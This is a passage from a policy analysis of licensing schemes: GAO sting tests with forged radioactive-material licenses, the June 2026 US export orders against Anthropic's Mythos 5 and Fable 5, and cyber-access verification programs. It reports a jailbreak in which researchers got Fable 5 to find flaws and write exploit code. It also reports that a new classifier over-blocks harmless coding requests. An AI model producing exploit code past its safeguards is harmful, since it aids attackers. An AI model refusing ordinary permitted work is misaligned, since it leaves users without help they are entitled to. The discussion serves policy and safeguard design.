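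All three regulators had guidance not to presume good faith, so the outcome depended on how closely each official looked. In its periodic reviews of its own offices and the states, the NRC had rated the regulator that issued the license satisfactory in every area, while one of the two that refused had recently been under special supervision because of problems with its licensing staff. Three cases are too few to estimate how often an invented company would get a license, but the test shows that a site visit can become a formality.

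In both tests, the investigators then altered the paper license so that they could order more than the original allowed. In 2007 one supplier's representative said that the company checked orders against the limit on the customer's copy but did not ask the NRC whether the copy was accurate. In 2016 the two orders together reached category 2, for which regulators require much stricter security.

For the third test, GAO used forged licenses instead of applying for one. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), its investigators sent the forgeries to two American vendors, and both shipped a category 3 quantity. The investigators refused the packages on delivery, so the material stayed under the control of the shippers and vendors. A foreign vendor, however, checked the license with the state regulator, although US rules did not require this and the vendor stood to lose the sale. The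 state recognized the forgery and alerted the FBI.

The site visits introduced after the earlier tests could not have stopped these purchases, because the buyers never met an examiner. An entity-specific authorization needs a check when officials issue it and another when the holder uses it. GAO applied for licenses five times and obtained them twice. In the purchases it describes, five sellers accepted an altered or forged license and one asked the regulator about it.

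### Stricter checks for the largest quantities

The NRC strengthened the second check for categories 1 and 2. Before transferring these quantities, the sender must confirm the recipient's license with the regulator or through an online system that the NRC opened in 2013. These rules cover about 11,000 transfers a year. The NRC says GAO did not target categories 1 and 2 because GAO agrees that the controls work. GAO says only that sellers must verify those licenses. Because the 2022 test did not target these categories, it did not show whether the controls would stop a determined forger.

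For category 3, the NRC has improved only the first check. Since 2019 its guidance has required an in-person visit to every unknown applicant, and GAO now considers its recommendation on those visits fulfilled. A seller may still rely on a copy of the buyer's license. In December 2021 the Commission told its staff to draft a rule that would make sellers verify category 3 licenses as well, but in March 2024 the commissioners tied 2–2 and the proposal failed. The Commission had also tied 2–2 in 2009 on whether to add category 3 sources to the national tracking system.

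The failed rule would also have tightened general licensing by letting owners transfer a generally licensed device with a category 3 quantity only to someone with a specific license, according to an NRC notice (2024). Because the rule failed, users can still acquire, without individual review, some devices that contain enough radioactive material to injure a person permanently if it escapes its shielding.

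In *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability Rulemaking*, Wright voted against the new checks on applicants and transfers, while Crowell voted to publish the proposed rule, citing the weaknesses that GAO had found. According to GAO, the NRC had taken no further action on verification as of March 2026. It had also postponed work on security features that would make licenses harder to forge, and expects to finish testing them in early 2027.

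The NRC and GAO disagree partly about which harms to count. The NRC considers deaths and immediate injuries from radiation, which a dirty bomb with a category 3 quantity of radioactive material would be unlikely to cause. GAO also counts deaths during evacuations and cleanup costs. In 2019, an accident involving less than a category 3 quantity at the University of Washington cost $156 million.

ANS's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger* reports that the NRC also argued that immediate requirements could disrupt safe medical, academic and industrial work. This argument is not very convincing, because GAO was asking for little more than a phone call before each sale, and sellers already make a similar check for thousands of transfers of more dangerous material each year.

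It is harder to say how likely an attack is, or whether an attacker would seek a license. Checking buyers' licenses does not prevent theft by employees. In April 2019, police arrested an Arizona technician who had stolen three radiography devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, intended to release the radioactive material at a shopping mall.

### More general licenses in the 2026 proposal

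In May 2026 the NRC proposed to extend general licensing to more portable and fixed gauges, some diagnostic medical uses, more analytical instruments and more laboratory tests. Users of these "standard general licenses" would have to register, pay a fee, certify that they understand the rules and keep their stock of material below set limits. The NRC would inspect them much as it inspects specific licensees, according to Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* (2026). A user that wanted to work in a nonstandard way could still apply for a specific license. The executive order behind the proposal set a deadline of November 23, 2026, for final rules.

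Every user of the new licenses would have to register, so the NRC would have a better record of them than it had of gauge owners in the 1990s. The proposal would do less to keep out fake companies. In 2007, GAO's invented company obtained a specific license for equipment typically used at construction sites, and many portable gauges of that kind could come under the new general license. How well registration would screen out such a company depends on how closely officials check the entries, and the NRC has drafted guidance for those checks. The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which also changes many other rules, would save industry, the states and the agency only about $3 million in total.

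The same proposal would relax two of the safeguards the NRC adopted in 2000. Holders of devices under the 1959 license could keep an unused device for three years instead of two, and would have to check devices held for future use twice a year instead of every quarter.

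## The June 2026 export orders on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States had no statute for approving AI models, so the government used export law to restrict two of them. Over 18 days the Commerce Department sent three letters to Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models. The first required a license for every foreign user, the second exempted named organizations, and the third withdrew the requirement in return for promises.

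Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

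The government had seen Fable 5 before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. If so, Fable 5 was released with informal government permission, which lasted three days.

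### A license for every foreign user

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model, according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered every destination and any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply.

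On paper, the orders required an entity-specific authorization, and Anthropic could apply for it through BIS's usual online system, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* explains. Many accounts nonetheless call the orders a ban. A license for named parties does not suit a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Anthropic also had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it couldn't keep serving Americans while it sought permission for everyone else. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in the dispute. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

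Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

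Anthropic considered the finding minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the order could not have kept this particular ability from Chinese military intelligence. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but within two days more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

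The better argument for the order is that officials could not yet know how serious the problem was. Since both products run on the same model, a more powerful jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given the public the abilities that Anthropic was reserving for its partners. That might justify pausing Fable 5 during an investigation, but it doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the model with few safeguards. Officials may have been concerned about those users. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. This reportedly referred to a South Korean telecommunications company.

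### A list of approved users

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15 and then talked with them almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. For the organizations named in Annex A to the letter, "a license will no longer be required". The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable, but according to Semafor, the exemption allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies.

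The annex gave these organizations something like validated end user status. Foreign governments, foreign companies and ordinary customers didn't know when they would get access. The approved organizations had little assurance of keeping their access, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

### Withdrawal in return for commitments

On June 30, Lutnick wrote in a third letter that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

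The German broadcaster DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. It offered the government expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard. It is unclear which of these promises Commerce could enforce by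 reimposing the license requirement. According to Spencer Fane, neither side had published the exact terms behind the letter as of mid-July.

| Period in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **June 9 to 12** | No license; partners chosen by Anthropic | No license; open to the public |
| **June 12 to 26** | License for any foreign person; off for everyone | License for any foreign person; off for everyone |
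| **June 26 to 30** | No license for the organizations in Annex A, their foreign staff and Anthropic's | License for any foreign person; still off for everyone |
| **From June 30** | No license; access still limited to partners | No license; public access again from July 1 |

The final arrangement is neither an individual license nor a general one. Anthropic needs no license, but it has made promises that no other developer has to keep, and competitors have no published conditions they could meet to avoid a similar order. The government still had influence over access after the license requirement ended. On June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with officials to extend Mythos 5 to more of its American and foreign partners. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude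 Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, though no statute required such an approval.

### The two provisions behind the first letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

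The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk that exports will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The category is narrow, and a letter published by the Office of Senator Wyden points out that it leaves out civilian agencies such as China's Ministry of State Security. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a license for every foreign person in every country.

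The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports, which in the U.S. Code covers the release of "technology or source code". For example, a foreign engineer at an American company might read the plans for a controlled machine and could then build one elsewhere. A foreign user of Fable 5 sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this as access to a capability crossing the border while the technology stays where it is.

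BIS had previously treated this difference as decisive. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Businesses relied on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had not restricted remote use of models. Mayer Brown also notes that export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and that Lutnick's June 12 letter did not identify any item for which the Claude models were needed.

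Opponents of the order also pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress that would let BIS control remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. This is fairly weak evidence, because legislators also write bills to settle a doubt. BIS's own opinions are a stronger objection. An agency can change its reading of a law, but BIS made this change in a private letter to one company, and other businesses that sell software over the internet had to guess whether it applied to them. Mayer Brown warned that providers of cloud-based tools for finding security flaws could face similar controls next.

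### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

On June 23, Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sued the government over the orders in federal court in Washington, DC, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. The company, based in San Jose, California, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada.

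Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime. According to the complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that no existing export classification covers cloud access to an AI model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Anthropic did not join the case, although it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

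Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion then dropped the suit, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore never decided whether remote access to a model can be an export. If Commerce sends another such letter, the next customer will have to file a new suit, and a restriction lasting two or three weeks may again end before a judge rules.

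### What the shutdown cost

Nobody has published a reliable total for the losses. American customers bore some of them even though the order did not restrict Americans, because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreigners. Their contracts often gave little help. Spencer Fane observes that 18 days is longer than the brief outages for which providers usually give a credit, but may be too short to let a customer end the contract. The firm now advises customers to negotiate terms for a government shutdown and to make sure their suppliers can switch to another model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to assess whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A developer that already had such controls could have kept its American users online.

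Allied governments lost access along with everyone else. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, was evaluating the models when they went offline, so the order interrupted work that might have found further weaknesses. Mythos 5 was also a tool for defending computer networks, and Axios reports that losing it set back allies' cyber capabilities. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

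Some of the disruption continued after June 30 because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a minor jailbreak would reveal little of value to an attacker. Making them even stricter may have done more harm than good if the reported technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

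There is little evidence of how the orders affected Anthropic's finances. The forecasting company FutureSearch modeled Anthropic's likely value 90 days ahead. The low-end estimate was about $627 billion during the shutdown and about $720 billion after it, while the middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. In this model, the order mainly made bad outcomes for investors worse, but these are one forecaster's estimates, not measured losses. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus for selling shares to the public that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation. Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, so the warning does not show how much the June orders cost Anthropic.

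Five senators worried in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) that customers would turn to Chinese models, which are cheap and which Washington can't switch off. They reported that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after June 12. They did not show that the order caused the rise, and a higher share price is weak evidence that customers switched. Still, a business that had lost its main model without notice had a good reason to keep a second supplier.

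### Speed and missing reasons

The Commerce Department defended its handling of the case partly by citing its speed. "In just two weeks, we have worked diligently" to protect both American leadership in AI and national security, its spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor on June 26. That was quick compared with ordinary export licensing, but Commerce was ending a shutdown that its own order had caused. Applicants waiting for a first license have not usually had to switch off a product that people already use.

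The department could act so quickly on June 12 because an is-informed letter requires very little procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments don't have to sign off on such letters as they do on license applications, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order, Kessler replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call", and said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

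Kessler credited that kind of evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office within Commerce. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the new classifier and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The order may still have been justified, because strong safeguards can have a gap. But without seeing the government's evaluation, outsiders cannot tell what risk the government found that pre-release testing had missed.

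This is the critics' main complaint. Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On June 18, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick asking for the evidence (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Finally, they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler's answer about is-informed letters does not settle this last question, because Commerce's letter to Anthropic relied on the act as well as on the regulations.

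Other authorities act quickly and still give reasons. The DEA must hold a hearing after an emergency suspension, and BIS itself must explain why it intends to refuse an ordinary license. Commerce could have stopped access on June 12 and sent Anthropic a written account of the evidence within days, keeping any secret parts classified. Instead, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence when the company announced the shutdown. The June 30 letter includes no criteria for a future order and no right to a hearing or appeal.

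A published standard would also help developers that have never received a letter. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale of jailbreak severity. It would score a technique on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic argues that the Amazon technique added nothing to what weaker models could do, so it would presumably score low on the first measure. A government could set a threshold on such a scale, though the companies helping to write the scale have an interest in making it lenient. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use an existing holding category on its control list to publish the technical features that concern it, once it has identified them.

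In August, the five senators asked the administration for public standards, a way for companies to answer the evidence against them, and eventually a statute. Ten days before the first letter, the president had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on model releases. When asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

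## Who may use the strongest models first: company and government access lists

Anthropic and OpenAI chose who could use their most capable models for security work before the US government had a procedure for doing so. Their access lists work like entity-specific authorizations, but they are not permits in Biber and Ruhl's sense, because no statute forbids using the models and the permission comes from a seller. Each company can still enforce its list because it runs the model on computers it controls. It does not owe applicants the reasons or hearing that a public agency usually must provide.

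### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic therefore gave it first to organizations that could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

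The first group was 11 named partners (including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks made with the system owner's permission. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

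On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organization had to meet security requirements before getting access. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

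Anthropic considered this far too few. It expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers to need such capabilities, too many to examine as closely as the first partners. In August it began to offer some of the benefits without individual review. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product, open to business customers on its Enterprise plan, that runs Mythos 5 in the background. The customer receives a list of flaws in its own code and suggested patches, but cannot prompt the model and so cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic can therefore review the product instead of every user, as the NRC does with gauges that contain radioactive material.

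### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 6, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program for security teams that need to use the models directly, and moved the Glasswing members into the program's top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Typical work** | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Testing power grids, flight systems or payments between banks |
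| **Who may apply** | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| **Approved users** | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None |
| **US government's part in the review** | None stated | None stated | Reviews each application with Anthropic |

An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with one outside credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services and employ at least two certified testers.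 It must also supply a recent contract, test report or client reference.

Red Team applicants also attest that they run background checks and use only devices that their organization controls. The rules for the most dangerous pathogens similarly rely on employers to judge whether their own staff are suitable. But government inspectors also visit a pathogen laboratory before approving it, which provides stronger evidence than an attestation.

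Approval mainly changes which safeguards apply. Like their predecessors, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Each tier of the program relaxes the safeguards further, but every tier forbids some uses, including extortion, election interference and attacks that flood a system to shut it down. Most members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Approval covers only an organization's own security work, so a firm needs a second approval to use the model for clients.

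Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

The lowest tier, with its two-day target, is close to registration with an identity check, while the highest involves a full review of each case. Scrutiny rises with the harm a user could do, broadly as Biber and Ruhl recommend.

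Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program lets vetted researchers use Mythos 5.2 for biology. The company restricts the model's biology abilities because people could use them to create weapons. The program controls access to a model's help, so unlike the Federal Select Agent Program, it can apply to researchers who hold no pathogens.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added higher tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The program is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products OpenAI introduced in May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. OpenAI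 names US Bank and the security company Zscaler among the participants.

Blue covers defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking patches, and adults may apply for it as individuals. Red covers advanced security testing and is normally open only to organizations. Approved users get fewer refusals, but OpenAI decides this model by model. For example, Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires another approval on top of Red. The permission thus covers a user and a list of models, much as a DEA registration covers a handler and a list of drug schedules.

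Individuals must pass a government ID check and a "know-your-customer" identity check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key to sign in, which makes an approved account harder to steal. Organizations describe their security capabilities and planned work. OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is vague enough to justify many refusals. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Approved customers may use Daybreak only for their own security work unless they join a separate partner program.

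Under OpenAI's terms for business customers, a member must report any material change to the information in its application. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If an individual fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed access from some individual Blue users because of an error in its verification process. It apologized, but the users had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access.

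### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, hours after Anthropic announced the expansion of Glasswing. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for involving the government in decisions the companies had been making themselves (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks, sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and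 the government select those partners together. Under the order, early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order includes no criteria for choosing among applicants.

The government's 30 days of access come before the release to trusted partners, not the release to the public. The executive order does not limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so it does not set how long everyone else must wait. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

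The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or "preclearance" for releasing a model. This gives developers limited protection, because another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department could therefore impose its license requirement on Anthropic ten days later, under export law, without contradicting the text of the order.

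The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could also attract attackers. Because the order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities, the process does not cover a model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology.

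### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

The government was influencing access before it had finished the framework. OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to a July 17 CNBC report reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The restriction did not last, and OpenAI now lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models available with standard safeguards to customers without Daybreak approval. It reserves GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red organizations.

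OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, since it was not an order. But after Commerce's action against Anthropic in June, no developer could be sure that it could refuse without consequences. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that action affects companies' compliance with the voluntary process.

CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, takes the report to mean that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists now needed government approval. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve AI releases by private companies.

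The report and the denial can both be accurate, because the official denied approving releases, while CNBC's sources described control over who gets access. A government can let a company decide when to release a model to the public and still choose who may use it before then.

Anthropic's statements support part of CNBC's account. In August it said it was expanding access through Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government", and under its current terms the government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. The terms do not specify who decides if the two disagree, and they do not mention any government review for the two lower tiers, where a company can get Mythos 5.2 with fewer safeguards relaxed. So by late 2026 the government had an acknowledged role in choosing the users with the fewest restrictions, but only anonymous sources said it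 controlled the whole list.

Constantin attributes the change to Gold Eagle, a program the White House launched that week, but that connection is doubtful. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws from government and industry and coordinates repairs. The executive order covers the clearinghouse and the selection of trusted partners in separate sections. The administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, which made it harder to tell whether the program had any part in selecting partners.

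### A framework that few have read

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. Days before the deadline, it was still unclear how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model and whether taking part would really be voluntary, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026).

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). More than a month later, the text was still not public (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

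Companies that wanted early access had the same difficulty as developers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports widespread confusion about the trusted-partner program and says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America."

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It was also unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as the United Kingdom, whose AI Security Institute has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

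The companies have continued to change their programs. Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available through its verification programs in November. From December 15, it will require Defense Access organizations to replace long-lasting digital access keys, which a thief could reuse, with more secure methods. Applicants can read Anthropic's security requirements in detail, including the type of sign-in, but the federal government has not published a standard for becoming a trusted partner.

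### Time to repair software

The main argument for early access is that defenders need time. Attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds software flaws, but defenders have to confirm each flaw, write a patch and get users to install it, while an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers can exploit flaws before defenders have fixed them.

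Glasswing provides some evidence that defenders used their time well. By early June, its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. The figure counts discoveries rather than repairs, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now confirming, reporting and patching the flaws. Three security organizations wrote in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers using AI can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. This makes a head start more valuable, but a few weeks may not be enough.

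The head start is also temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Any time a hospital or utility spends waiting for approval shortens its head start. Organizations outside Glasswing could still use weaker public models. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's scanning product, then running on the public model Claude Opus 4.8, had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

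Anthropic's later test results show how quickly a restricted model can lose its lead. On one of the company's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent, while Opus 5.5, which is generally available, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards removed. Keeping a particular model private had become less important than deciding who could use a public one without its safeguards. This favors a continuing system of verification over a temporary head start, because someone must still decide who may bypass a model's safeguards after its public release.

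### Secret criteria and large firms

Critics object most strongly to the secrecy. The government has good reason to classify the benchmark, since publishing it could show attackers which techniques worry the NSA and let developers train their models to score below the threshold. But the order calls for classifying only the benchmarking process, so agencies could publish the qualifications of a trusted partner without revealing any test questions. Anthropic already publishes the evidence it wants from applicants for Red Team Access.

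Applicants still have little recourse under the companies' published criteria. Anthropic lets them reapply with better evidence, which helps if a document was missing but helps less if the company misjudged them. OpenAI's support staff cannot reverse a failed identity check. The executive order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that the government keeps off the trusted-partner list cannot use the order to sue for a place.

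Secrecy and selection both tend to favor large firms. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the framework were large, while the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. A large developer that knows the rules can plan its testing and release dates around them, while a small one may hesitate to publish a model's weights if it does not know whether the government expects to see them first.

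Choosing early users by the harm an attack could do naturally favors companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. This is reasonable for security, because fixing a widely used operating system protects everyone who runs it, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, while a smaller competitor had to do without the model. CNBC notes that developers' early-access lists often included major business customers, so the developers had a commercial interest in whom they chose.

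The later programs reduce this advantage somewhat. Anthropic admits individual researchers and open-source maintainers to its lowest tier and has set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software. OpenAI invites critical infrastructure organizations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to request subsidized access, though its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* promises neither funding nor approval. The executive order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Many of these organizations have few security staff, so a place on an access list may help them less than a product that finds flaws and proposes repairs without anyone needing to know how to direct the model.

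## AI laws in force: China's approval of named services and Europe's rules by category

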